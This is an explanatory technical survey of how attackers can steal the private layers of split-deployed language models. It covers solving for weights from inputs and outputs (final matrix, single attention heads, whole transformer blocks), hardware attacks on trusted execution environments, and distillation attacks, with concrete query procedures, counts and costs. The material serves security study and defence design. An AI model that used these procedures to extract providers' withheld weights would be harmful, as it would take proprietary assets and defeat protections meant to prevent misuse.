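# Stealing the private layers of split AI models by reconstruction and distillation

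## What split deployment is and what an attacker can see

Split deployment runs some layers of an AI model on the user's machine and the rest on a server or in protected hardware. The user holds the weights (the learned numbers) of the public layers. The provider withholds the weights of the private layers, and without them the model produces nothing useful. To get the whole model, an attacker therefore needs to rebuild only the private layers. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker works out the private weights, or the exact function they compute, from the private layers' inputs and outputs. In a distillation attack, the attacker trains a substitute to imitate the original's answers. An attacker can also retrain the missing layers from data without using the server, or start from a public model related to the victim. If any of these methods works, the attacker has a replica, a complete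 model that joins the public layers to the substitutes and runs without the provider.

### The layer stack

The models at issue are mostly language models built as transformers, which are stacks of near-identical layers. Text first becomes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. In the notation of Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, an embedding matrix turns each token into a vector of D numbers, and these vectors together form h₀. Layer j then computes

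hⱼ = Lⱼ(hⱼ₋₁).

Each row of hⱼ is one token's hidden state at that depth. Inside a layer, an attention step mixes information across positions (in text generators, only from earlier positions to later ones), and a feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the hidden states into logits, one score for every entry in the vocabulary. A decoding rule picks the next token from those scores and appends it to the text, and the process repeats.

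Each token's hidden state is a vector of the same length D at every depth, so a provider can split the model between any two layers. Only one vector per token has to cross the split.

### One request through a three-part split

Cunningham (2026), in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, built a split of Mistral 7B, a model with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. The user's graphics card runs the embedding, layers 0 and 1, layers 30 and 31, and the final matrix. A rented cloud machine runs the 28 layers in between. Mistral's weights are public and Cunningham wanted to keep text away from the cloud, so this system hides no layers from the user. A provider who withheld layers 2 to 29 of its own model would produce the same traffic, though:

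1. The user's machine splits the prompt into tokens, embeds them and runs the first two layers.
2. It sends the resulting hidden states to the server, along with position information. At two bytes per number, one hidden state takes about 8 KB.
3. The server runs its 28 layers and sends back hidden states of the same size.
4. The user's machine runs the last two layers, computes the logits and picks a token.
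5. The new token goes round the same loop. This time only its own hidden state crosses, because the server keeps a cache of attention results for the earlier tokens.

With round trips of 80 to 85 milliseconds, plain token-by-token generation ran at 7.8 to 10.9 tokens a second.

No text, logits or weights cross the boundary, but the user ends up with a full record of the private layers' inputs and outputs. In *From Prompts to Responses*, Gu, Ye and Liu (2026) call the three parts head, body and tail, and calculate that a prompt of n tokens and a reply of m tokens require n + m − 1 hidden states to be sent each way. A 500-token prompt with a 500-token reply leaves 999 input-output pairs on the user's machine. The pairs are not independent, because attention makes each returned vector also depend on the vectors for all earlier positions.

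Other splits expose different information to an attacker, because the split location (where the private layers sit in the stack) determines what the user's machine sends and receives.

| Private layers | The user's machine sends | The user's machine receives |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom (near the input) | token numbers | hidden states |
| Middle | hidden states | hidden states |
| Top (near the output) | hidden states | logits, probabilities or only the chosen token |

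Fan and Wang study a two-part split in which the client runs a few early layers, the top layers are private, and the client gets back only the final result. *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes SOLID, a design that keeps a few bottom layers private instead.

### Why providers split models

Providers most often split a model to save money. *SLIP* (2024) and its companion paper *SLIP-SEC* (2025) start from the same dilemma. Growing demand gives model owners a reason to move computation from the secure cloud to cheaper laptops, phones and edge servers, but theft is much easier there, and *SLIP-SEC* describes trained weights as valuable proprietary assets. If the device does most of the computation and the provider keeps a small but necessary piece of the model, the provider saves on computing without giving the model away.

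Customers also have reasons to want split deployment. Hospitals, for example, want to adapt a model to their work but are often not allowed to upload patient data to an outside service. Huang and colleagues propose split deployment for such customers because they can fine-tune the public layers on their own premises. Splitting also keeps raw text on the user's device, which was Cunningham's aim.

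Some providers also worry about misuse. Anyone who holds all the weights can try to train away the model's safety behaviour, and the provider cannot take the weights back. A provider that runs the private layers on its own server can at least refuse service. Lastly, if several parties each hold some of the layers, none can run the model alone, so each could in principle veto any use of it (model splitting for shared governance). Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, build such an arrangement to share revenue among people who pool their computers to train a model.

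How strong a defence must be depends on which of these purposes it serves. A provider protecting its investment can tolerate a theft that costs nearly as much as training from scratch. A defence meant to prevent misuse fails if the attacker gets even a mediocre replica that keeps the dangerous skill.

### Remote server or protected hardware

The private layers can run on a remote server that the provider owns, where the provider can log every query, limit the number of queries and close accounts. The alternative is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a version in which the hardware encrypts memory with keys that the host operating system never holds. Attestation lets a remote party verify the protected set-up.

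A TEE on the user's own machine puts the attacker much closer to the private layers. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) assumes an attacker who, once the provider has installed the model, controls everything else on the device and every channel into and out of the TEE. This attacker can query the private layers continuously, as fast as the hardware allows, with no limit on the number of queries unless the code inside the TEE enforces one.

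*MirageNet* (2026) optimistically assumes that the TEE is perfectly secure. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD acknowledged that researchers had compromised encrypted data by physically tapping a server's memory bus. AMD planned no fix because its technology is not meant to stop physical attacks. A user who owns the machine has the physical access such an attack requires.

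*MirageNet* cites scarce storage and computing power as reasons not to put the whole model inside the isolated region, and Huang and colleagues call the slowdown for large models prohibitive. This argument is getting weaker on server-class hardware, since NVIDIA's confidential mode now extends the isolated region to the graphics processor and covers all the weights in use. A customer with such a machine could run the whole model inside that region, and the wish to customise would be a better reason for exposing layers than hardware limits.

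A TEE can also protect the user's data from the provider. *SpliTEE* (2026) places one on the provider's server to hide the user's prompt.

### What the attacker has to work with

Every attacker considered here has the public weights. Most papers assume that the attacker also knows the architecture. Huang and colleagues, for example, assume that the attacker knows the design of the private layers but not their weights, and they cite earlier findings that distillation works markedly better when the substitute shares that design. Knowing the design seems a mild assumption, because the private layers of a transformer usually have the same design as the public ones.

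The kind of query matters more. An attacker who sends only text can feed the private layers only hidden states that some text produces. But if the private layers are in the middle or at the top, the attacker's own machine computes the hidden states, and the attacker can replace them with any vector, such as all zeros or the same vector with one number changed slightly. The server will process these vectors unless it checks for odd inputs. Being able to choose any vector helps an attacker solve for the weights. If the private layers are at the bottom, the attacker can't choose arbitrary vectors because the input is a token number.

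The outputs an attacker receives vary just as much. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) rank a classifier's possible outputs from least to most informative: a label alone, some or all of the scores, and raw logits. They expect attacks to improve with each step. A language model's least informative output is a single token. Mistral's vocabulary has about 32,000 entries, so one token carries at most 15 bits, while one hidden state takes up 65,536 bits, though not all of them are informative.

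During training, gradients also cross the boundary. A gradient shows how the model's error would change if each number in a hidden state changed. *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) lists gradients among the signals that appear only in training, so an attacker usually can't get them from a finished model. *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2023) tested how well an attacker could copy a model using gradients when the server reveals no predictions. Many clients trained the model jointly, and the server held the later layers. With five layers of a small image classifier withheld, an attacker who had none of the original training data still built a copy with about 85% accuracy, compared with 91.89% for the original model. The attacks failed badly when the server held many layers.

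Li and colleagues also sort attackers by whether they have only random noise, a similar public dataset, or part of the real training set. When attackers had real training data, one of the most effective attacks trained the missing layers without using the gradients. This suggests that an attacker may not need the server's answers, although the experiments used image models far smaller than current language models.

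The last resource is a public model related to the victim. Jagielski and colleagues mention two cases, one where the provider has released a smaller distilled version of the victim and one where it has fine-tuned the victim from a public model. In the second case, the attacker may already hold weights close to the missing ones. Cunningham also concedes that splitting a public model protects much less unless someone has altered the withheld layers.

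Most research on split models studies the opposite attack, in which the server's operator recovers the user's text from the hidden states. In that literature, "reconstruction" usually means rebuilding text. Using this kind of attack, Fan and Wang recovered prompts with a precision above 95% on all ten models they tried.

### Three grades of success

A claim that someone "stole" a model can mean three quite different things.

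In the weakest sense, a replica matches the original if it gets similar scores on the same tasks. Huang and colleagues measure this with the distillation ratio, which is the replica's benchmark score divided by the original's, averaged over benchmarks. Two models can have a ratio of 1 and still behave differently. If each answers 60% of the questions correctly, they could give the same answer to as few as 20% of them.

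A stronger result is a replica that gives the same outputs on nearly all inputs. Jagielski and colleagues call the rate of agreement on a chosen distribution of inputs *fidelity*. Its limit is functional equivalence, where the replica's output equals the original's for every possible input. This is hard to reach with ordinary training. They repeatedly trained small classifiers on images of clothing, using one set of labels from a victim model. Even with identical starting weights and data order, which left only hardware randomness, agreement peaked at 93.7% on test images and 65.7% on random inputs. Those figures may be too pessimistic for split models, because the attacker starts with the public layers already correct, but agreement may still be lower on unfamiliar inputs. Jagielski and colleagues also show that checking for equivalence is NP-hard in general (no efficient method is known),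 even with both sets of weights in hand, so experimenters usually have to test on samples.

The strongest result is recovery of the weights themselves, up to harmless symmetries. These are changes to the weights that leave the function untouched, and no amount of querying can reveal which version the provider has. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes several for transformers. Attention runs in parallel units called heads, for instance, and their order is arbitrary. Within a head, a query matrix Q and a key matrix K act on the input X only through the product XQ(XK)ᵀ. Replace Q by QM and K by K(M⁻¹)ᵀ, for any invertible matrix M, and the result is

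XQM · M⁻¹KᵀXᵀ = XQKᵀXᵀ,

exactly as before. A similar exchange works between the value and output matrices. Real models allow somewhat less freedom than this, because common ways of encoding position restrict it, as *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) points out.

The freedom also ends at the cut, because the public layers only work with hidden states in one particular coordinate system, which a substitute has to match. Long and colleagues use this as a defense by repeatedly applying random invertible transforms at the boundaries between participants. The complete model behaves as before, even after 10,000 transforms, but pieces that an attacker collects at different times no longer work together.

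### Reported thefts

Nobody seems to have publicly reported a theft of private layers from a live split deployment. The nearest cases involve models that providers host in full, where the attacker learns from the model's outputs and has no public layers to build on. On 8 September 2026, the US NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the agencies named six firms and said these firms had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions with American models since at least late 2024.

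The lack of reported thefts is weak evidence that split deployment is safe. Targets may be rare. Meta's *How an online gifting site is using Llama* (2024) describes how Untukmu.AI, an Indonesian gift-recommendation platform, runs the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B on the customer's device and the other 31 on its own servers. The company uses the openly released model without fine-tuning, so an attacker could download the server's layers instead of stealing them. A provider would also have little chance of noticing a thief who worked offline against a TEE.

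## Solving for the private weights from inputs and outputs

An attacker who sees both the inputs and outputs of the private layers may be able to recover the weights without training anything. Each query gives equations in the unknown weights, and with enough equations the attacker can solve for them. Ordinary linear algebra is enough for a single private matrix, and one attention head takes only a little more work. Whole transformer blocks are much harder. Researchers first recovered their weights in 2026, on small blocks with synthetic weights.

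### The final matrix

The easiest target is the final matrix W, which produces the logits. W has one row per vocabulary entry and D columns, and the logits for a hidden state h are Wh.

Take a model with a vocabulary of four tokens and hidden states of two numbers, and let the rows of W be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three prompts might give:

| Prompt | Hidden state | Logits |
|---|---|---|
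| A | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| B | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| C | (−1, 3) | (−1, 3, 2, −5) |

Someone who sees only the logits can work out the model's width, D. Prompt C's logits equal twice prompt A's minus prompt B's, and every further prompt will also give a combination of A's and B's. Each prompt returns four logits, but they vary in only two independent directions, so D is 2. In general, if the logit vectors are the columns of a matrix Q, then Q = WH, where the columns of H are the unseen hidden states. As prompts are added, the rank of Q (its number of independent columns) stops growing at D.

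The logits also reveal W up to multiplication by an invertible matrix. Placing A's and B's logits side by side gives a matrix W̃ with rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 5). This equals WG, where G is the 2 × 2 matrix whose columns are the hidden states of A and B. W̃ can replace W if the layers below supply G⁻¹h instead of h. The logits alone are not enough to work out G.

Real outputs contain rounding errors, so no logit vector is an exact mixture of the others. Singular value decomposition handles this by finding perpendicular directions in which the logit vectors vary and giving each a size, called its singular value. The first D singular values are large and the rest are rounding noise, so the width is the number of values before the sharp drop. The first D directions, scaled by their singular values, serve as W̃.

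In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) first tested this on six open models and found the width to within one dimension for five of them. For GPT-2 Small, they counted 757 dimensions instead of 768, and found that the model's hidden states do occupy only 757. With the best choice of G, the recovered matrices differed from the true ones by a root-mean-square error of 0.0006 or less, compared with 0.02 for a randomly initialised matrix.

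Commercial services did not return full logit vectors. OpenAI's service returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues used a large bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside the token that was already first. Once the bias is removed, the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits. Repeating this across the vocabulary gives the whole logit vector up to an additive constant. With OpenAI's permission, they ran the attack on five of its models.

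| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed the widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. After the disclosure, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Finlayson and colleagues (2024) found the same weakness around the same time, which Carlini and colleagues took as a sign that malicious actors would probably find it too.

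Hiding the scores doesn't fully prevent the attack. If the service returns only the chosen token but still lets users add a bias to tokens' logits, an attacker can adjust the biases until a different token is chosen, and so measure the gap between the two logits. The best version of this attack took 3.7 queries per logit and recovered 18 bits of precision, compared with a quarter of a query and 23 bits when the service returned log-probabilities.

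### A private last layer on public ones

All five OpenAI models ran entirely on the company's servers, so G stayed unknown. Split deployment removes that protection. If the layers underneath are public, the attacker computes the hidden states at home and therefore knows G. In the toy example,

G⁻¹ = [−0.2, 0.6; 0.4, −0.2],

and multiplying W̃ by it gives back W exactly. The last row of W̃, for instance, is (0, 5), which becomes (2, −1).

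According to Carlini and colleagues, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2021) extracted a private final layer that sat on top of a public pretrained encoder, a transformer that turns text into hidden states for another layer to use. Such attacks are often called grey-box extraction because the attacker can see part of the model.

Knowing the hidden states also lets an attacker recover the weights of classifiers with few labels. The rank method needs more outputs than there are numbers in the hidden state. Language models usually meet this condition because of their large vocabularies, but most classifiers do not. A classifier with three labels returns three logits per query, so a matrix of its answers has rank at most three, whatever the width of the hidden state. If the attacker knows the hidden states and each has 768 numbers, then each label has 768 weights and perhaps one constant, and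 769 suitable queries are enough to solve for all three labels at once.

For a language model with Mistral 7B's dimensions, the final matrix W holds about 131 million weights (4,096 × 32,000), yet 4,096 linearly independent hidden states and their logits determine all of them. An attacker who can send any vector doesn't need to solve equations. Sending a vector with a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere returns the first column of W, moving the 1 to the second position returns the second column, and so on. If the server returns probabilities instead of logits, the attacker can't tell whether the same row has been added to every row of W. This ambiguity is harmless because such an addition shifts all the logits equally, which doesn't change the probabilities.

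An interface that returns only the chosen token is harder to attack, because the attacker learns only which logit was largest. But if the server always picks the most likely token, the attacker can move gradually from one hidden state towards another until the returned token changes. At that point two logits are equal, which gives the attacker an equation for the private weights, though each equation takes many queries.

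A provider who keeps only the final matrix private therefore gets very little protection. Also withholding a layer or two beneath it helps, because those layers aren't linear, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method past one layer. Even then, the matrix adds little protection if the server returns full logits, because the attacker can recover it up to G, undo its effect, and attack the layers below knowing both their inputs and, in unfamiliar coordinates, their outputs.

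### One attention head

Attention is harder because it contains a softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. In one head, the input X holds one hidden state per row, and the output is

softmax(XQ(XK)ᵀ / √r) XV,

where Q, K and V are the query, key and value matrices and r is the width of the head. Each output row is a weighted average of the rows of XV.

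ConcreteML, an open-source library for computing on encrypted data, includes an example that withholds one such head from the user. The model is GPT-2 Small, whose heads are 64 numbers wide. The user runs the rest of the model and sends encrypted hidden states to the server, which computes the withheld head. GPT-2's weights are public, so the example only stands in for a secret model, but it's a convenient test of whether withholding one head is enough protection.

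Folkerts and Tsoutsos, in *Testing Robustness of Homomorphically Encrypted Split Model LLMs*, showed how to copy the missing head by training a shadow head with the same design but its own weights. Each query contained eight rows of 768 random integers between −63 and 32, and the server returned eight rows of 64 numbers. They used gradient descent to reduce the mean squared difference between the shadow head's outputs and the server's. They trained on 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 queries, with 1,000 more for validation. The error fell to 0.0018, and to 0.0020 with only 1,000 queries. In the smallest run, the validation error lagged behind the training error for a while, and they concluded that 1,000 queries might be close to the minimum.

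A simple count suggests that the minimum could be lower. The three matrices contain

3 × 768 × 64 = 147,456

unknown weights, and each query returns 8 × 64 = 512 numbers. Since 147,456 / 512 = 288, it takes 288 queries to have as many equations as unknowns. This is only a count. Some equations may repeat what others already say, and gradient descent may need spare data to find a solution that exists. But it does explain why so few queries went so far: the private part is tiny compared with what crosses the boundary. GPT-2 XL, whose hidden states have 1,600 numbers, would need 600 queries by the same count, because the output of a head stays 64 numbers wide.

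Folkerts and Tsoutsos say that they steal the "exact weights", which for Q and K can only mean weights that compute the same function. Queries can determine the product QKᵀ, but they can determine Q and K individually only up to the invertible matrix M described earlier. V does not have this freedom because the head's output crosses the boundary directly and fixes V's coordinates. Here M has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, which account for that many of the unknowns. Queries can determine the remaining 143,360, which lowers the count to 280.

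The experiment also leaves some doubt about how good the copy is. The paper reports the error in the outputs but doesn't compare the weights or run the completed model on text. An error of 0.0018 is hard to judge without knowing how large the outputs usually are. The paper's explanation for the error is plausible, though. The server computes with rounded integers and the shadow head doesn't, so some error has to remain. The validation queries were also random. If the integers stood for large values, the softmax would have put nearly all the weight on one row, and the exact scores would have had little effect on the outputs. A shadow head could then match those outputs with a poor QKᵀ and do worse on real hidden states.

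### Solving for a head without training

In fact, an attacker who can choose the inputs can avoid gradient descent altogether. Send the same hidden state x in every row. Whatever the scores are, an average of identical rows is the row itself, so every output row is xV, and a series of such queries gives V. Next, send two different rows, a and b. The output for b is a weighted average of aV and bV, and since the attacker now knows both, the weight α on a is easy to read off. For two rows the softmax reduces to a function with a simple inverse:

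ln(α / (1 − α)) = bQKᵀ(a − b)ᵀ / √r.

If α is 0.8, the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39. With r = 64, bQKᵀ(a − b)ᵀ is therefore about 11.1. This is a linear equation in the entries of QKᵀ, and more pairs give more equations.

Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, proved that this works for a head that returns a single number. The number of queries grows with the square of the input width d, or only with r × d when the head is much narrower than the hidden state, as heads usually are. The method is sensitive to small errors when α is close to 1. An error of 0.0005 in α changes the logarithm by 0.002 when α is near one half, but can change it by 0.7 when α is 0.999. The researchers therefore chose inputs that keep α in a range where such errors have little effect, and proved that the method tolerates small errors in the answers under some conditions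 on the weights.

A real layer has many heads, and the attacker sees only their combined output. Bhattamishra and colleagues showed that the weights of such a layer are not identifiable in general. If two heads have the same score matrix (QKᵀ up to scaling), they always attend to the same tokens, and only the sum of their value parts affects the output. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that after merging such heads and dropping any whose value parts cancel, what remains is identifiable.

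To pull the heads apart, Kim and Kim use sequences with one altered token followed by m copies of another. As m grows, the altered token loses influence, and it loses it at a different rate in each head. After subtracting a baseline, the output is a sum with one term per head,

c₁r₁ / (m + r₁) + c₂r₂ / (m + r₂) + …,

where each r depends on that head's scores (it has nothing to do with the head width) and each c on its values. Suppose there are two heads, with r₁ = 1, c₁ = 2, r₂ = 3 and c₂ = 4. For m = 1, 2, 3 and 4, the sum is 4, 3.07, 2.5 and 2.11, and with exact arithmetic only one pair of heads fits those four values. In general, H heads need 2H values. Extra queries then match up the heads across different choices of tokens.

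The full procedure takes 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries, each returning one number. For GPT-2 Small, which has 12 heads and a width of 768, that is about 28 million queries. The procedure also assumes exact answers. For inexact answers, Kim and Kim bound the error in the weights by a constant times the error in the answers, but the constant depends on the model, and they construct a two-head example in which it can be arbitrarily large. Heads with similar rates are hard to tell apart if the answers are rounded at all.

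### What encryption protects

ConcreteML's head runs under fully homomorphic encryption. The user encrypts the hidden states, the server applies its weights to the encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and the user decrypts the result. The server learns nothing about the user's text, but the user has to receive the correct output for the service to be useful, and the attack needs that output. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) makes the same point about secure inference in general. It protects the inputs and the weights during the computation but doesn't stop the outputs from revealing information about the weights.

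Encryption also makes the weights harder to defend. A server that could read its queries might notice that an attacker's are random integers, unlike any hidden state that text produces. Under homomorphic encryption, the server can't read them and has to run any check on encrypted numbers, which limits the checks available. Encrypted computation is also slow, which pushed ConcreteML towards withholding so little of the model. Folkerts and Tsoutsos recommend a larger private part, with normalisation and attention across several layers, but every addition makes the service slower.

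They also claim that an attacker could disguise 1,000 queries as a single prompt, because each query is one token and a prompt can hold 4,096. That doesn't fit their own set-up, in which each query contains eight hidden states, so 1,000 queries contain 8,000. Still, an attacker could collect 8,000 hidden states from just a few long conversations.

### Deeper networks

Researchers outside the language-model field had worked on exact extraction for years, mostly on networks built from ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it's positive and zero otherwise. The network's output is therefore linear within each region of input space, and an attacker can work out the weights from the boundaries between regions.

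Suppose one neuron contributes 2 · max(0, 3x₁ − x₂) to the output. It contributes nothing on one side of the line 3x₁ = x₂, and on the other side it adds 6 to the output's slope in the x₁ direction and −2 in the x₂ direction. This change in slope creates a crease in the output along the line. An attacker who finds the crease and measures the change learns that the two weights have the ratio 3 to −1. The overall scale doesn't matter, because the next layer can compensate for it. The sign is harder to determine, because a neuron with weights −3 and 1 would produce the same crease, and the other neurons' contributions hide which side is active.

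Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov recovered networks this way one layer at a time, removing each layer once they had solved it. They extracted a digit classifier with 100,000 parameters in under an hour, using about 3 million queries, and the copy's output matched the original's to within 2⁻²⁵ (0.00000003) on every input. They needed full numerical outputs, 64-bit arithmetic and the ability to send any input. Their method found the signs by guessing, which takes exponentially longer as layers get wider.

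Later work removed several of these limits, as Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*. A 2024 method finds the signs in polynomial time, and in 2026 Liu and colleagues extended extraction to deeper layers. Other attacks now work when the network returns only a label. Chen and colleagues recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier from 1998, from labels alone. The attack took 12.65 hours and about 2.1 billion queries, and the largest error in any weight was around 10⁻¹¹.

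Deeper layers still take far more queries to recover. On a network with four hidden layers of 64 neurons, Chen and colleagues needed about 21 million queries for the first layer and 1.8 billion for the second. With nearly 5 billion queries, they recovered 26 of the 64 neurons in the third. They also supplied the true weights of the earlier layers at each stage, because the existing method for finding signs made mistakes in deep layers. This shortcut is less artificial in a split deployment, at least for the first private layer, because the attacker already holds the layers below it.

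### Whole transformer blocks

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues gave five reasons why attacks on ReLU networks didn't carry over to production language models:

- The models take tokens as input, so an attacker can't make tiny changes to it.
- They use activation functions other than ReLU.
- They contain attention, normalisation and residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output).
- They are orders of magnitude larger.
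- Their outputs have limited precision.

The first reason doesn't apply if the private layers are in the middle or at the top of a split model, because the attacker can then send them any hidden state. The second and third reasons held until 2026.

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (Zheng, Chen and Dong, 3 December 2026) recovers a complete block with both normalisation steps, both residual connections, up to eight attention heads and a feed-forward network. It tests feed-forward networks with ReLU and with SwiGLU, a smooth gated design that has no creases to search for. The attacker knows the block's design, chooses the input vectors, and sees only the output for the last token.

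The order of the steps is what makes the problem manageable:

1. Send one token at a time. With nothing else to attend to, every head gives that token all its weight, so attention becomes multiplication by a single matrix M that sums up all the heads. In the SwiGLU version, sending x and then −x and halving the difference cancels most of what the feed-forward network adds. For small x the remainder is negligible, and least squares gives M.
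2. With M known, the attacker can calculate what enters the feed-forward network for any single token, and what it must have added to the output. From these pairs the attacker solves for its weights.
3. With the feed-forward network known, the attacker can work backwards from the block's output to the output of attention. Sequences of several tokens, arranged symmetrically around the last one, then separate the heads.
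4. Finally, the attacker adjusts all the recovered weights together to fit the block's actual outputs.

In the second step for SwiGLU, Zheng and colleagues train a network with more neurons than the target to imitate it, instead of solving equations directly. They then use the imitation's curvature to find the directions of the target's neurons. Measuring curvature on the target itself would require tiny changes to the input, and rounding in 16-bit arithmetic would swamp the result. A method that aims to recover the exact function can therefore combine solving with training.

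The largest block had hidden states of 256 numbers and just over a million parameters. The relative error on new inputs depended heavily on the number format in which the target ran:

| Number format of the target | Largest relative error |
|---|---|
| 64-bit | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 32-bit | 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 0.0011 |
| 16-bit (BF16, with fewer digits and a wider range) | 0.0082 |

An error under 1% is good for BF16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. But it still matters when the private part contains several blocks, because any error in the first affects what the attacker can learn about the second. Zheng and colleagues point out that the attacker can't recover precision the server has rounded away, however careful the later calculations are.

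A concurrent attack by Lin and colleagues, from November 2026, does handle several blocks. According to Zheng and colleagues, it separates the layers by scaling the inputs up and down, and it allows for rotary position encodings, which many current models use to represent word order. The attacker sees the final hidden state of every token, which is what a user receives when the private layers are in the middle. But the experiments used small synthetic models and 128-bit arithmetic, which is far more precise than what a provider would run.

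Nobody has yet combined these results. The block that Zheng and colleagues solved has no position encodings, and both teams used synthetic weights. Trained models could be harder to solve. For example, the method can't determine a neuron's weights if no permitted input switches it on or off, and it needs the heads to be distinguishable from one another. Missing such a neuron matters little to a thief if real inputs never switch it either, but nearly identical heads could make the equations unstable.

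Size is also an obstacle. Zheng and colleagues used 0.26 to 0.47 queries per parameter at their largest scale. A single layer of Mistral 7B has roughly 220 million parameters, about 200 times as many as their block, so solving for it at the same rate would take 57 to 103 million queries. Sending them one after another would take 53 to 95 days at the 80-millisecond round trips that Cunningham measured. Batching could shorten that considerably, but a provider would still have plenty of time to notice. There is no network delay if the attacker is querying a TEE on their own machine.

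## Training a replacement on the server's answers

So far, solving for the weights of whole transformer blocks has worked only on small ones. Distillation is cruder, but it needs only ordinary prompts and standard training software. The substitute's weights may look nothing like the provider's, since only its behaviour has to match. Huang and colleagues have used distillation against a model with 70 billion parameters, although their replicas are much less exact than the blocks recovered by solving for the weights.

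### The attack as an algorithm

1. Choose queries that cover the skills worth stealing.
2. Run each query through the split model and record the answer. The answer may be the final text, the hidden states that the private layers return, or both.
3. Build the replica from a copy of the public layers, with a randomly initialised module of the same shape as the private layers in the gap.
4. Run a batch of queries through the replica and measure how far its outputs are from the recorded answers. This number is the loss.
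5. Change the trainable weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat with the next batch until the loss stops falling.
6. Test the replica and the original on the same benchmarks.

Huang and colleagues used 51,000 examples in their main attacks. Half came from the training questions of MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and half from Alpaca, a collection of instructions with answers. They trained in batches of 128 and went through the examples five times, for about 2,000 updates, or three times for the 70-billion-parameter model, for about 1,200 updates. They ran each attack with three random seeds, except on the largest model, which they attacked only once, so small differences in its results could be chance.

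### FT-all, FT-closed and SEM

The three variants differ in what the attacker compares and which weights the training may change.

| Variant | What the replica has to match | Loss | Weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-all | the whole model's output | cross-entropy | substitute and public layers |
| FT-closed | the whole model's output | cross-entropy | substitute only |
| SEM | the private layers' output | mean squared error | substitute only |

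For a prompt x and a recorded answer with tokens y₁ to yₘ, the cross-entropy loss is

−(1/m) Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the replica gives to the recorded token. If the recorded token is "Paris" and the replica gives it a probability of 0.2, that token adds −ln 0.2, or 1.61, to the sum. Raising the probability to 0.8 cuts this to 0.22.

SEM ignores the text. If h stands for the hidden states that enter the private layers P, and S is the substitute, the loss for each token is

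(1/D) ‖S(h) − P(h)‖²,

where D is the length of a hidden state. Suppose D is 2, the private layers return (1.0, −0.5) and the substitute returns (0.7, −0.1). The errors are 0.3 and 0.4, so the loss is (0.09 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.125.

FT-all lets the public layers adapt to an imperfect substitute, but it also changes weights that were already correct, and it uses the most memory because it trains every weight in the model. FT-closed leaves the correct weights unchanged. SEM takes the least computation per update, since the attacker can store the recorded pairs and train the substitute without running the rest of the model. It also learns from hidden states, which carry far more information than tokens. But SEM only works if the attacker can see the private layers' output, so it can't be used when those layers are at the top of the model and the server returns only the chosen token.

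It isn't clear whose answers the two text-based variants, FT-all and FT-closed, learned from. Huang and colleagues define the training labels as the victim's outputs. But to build the 51,000 examples, they describe sampling and formatting two datasets that come with their own answers, and no step in which the victim answers the questions. If the variants trained on the datasets' answers, they needed nothing from the server, and their results show what retraining alone can achieve. This doubt doesn't apply to SEM, because its targets can only come from the private layers.

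### Attacks on a private last layer

DarkneTZ, a 2020 design, protects a network's last layers with a TEE. To test this kind of defence on language models, Huang and colleagues withheld only the final decoder layer (the last transformer layer before the final matrix) and ran FT-all. In the version of their paper presented at the language-processing conference EMNLP in November 2025, the average distillation ratio was 88.9% for Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters), 86.5% for Llama2-7B, 77.9% for Llama2-70B and 73.7% for Mistral-7B.

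On Llama2-70B, the other two variants reached 78.1% and 77.4%, which is a tie given that each was run only once. The tie is surprising because SEM has much more information to learn from. One layer of Llama2-7B has about 200 million weights, and each hidden state it returns contains 4,096 numbers, so roughly 49,000 tokens would provide as many equations as unknowns. Even if the 51,000 examples averaged only 50 tokens each, they would provide about fifty times that many tokens. This doesn't guarantee a solution, but it suggests that the attacker had enough answers to do better than 78%.

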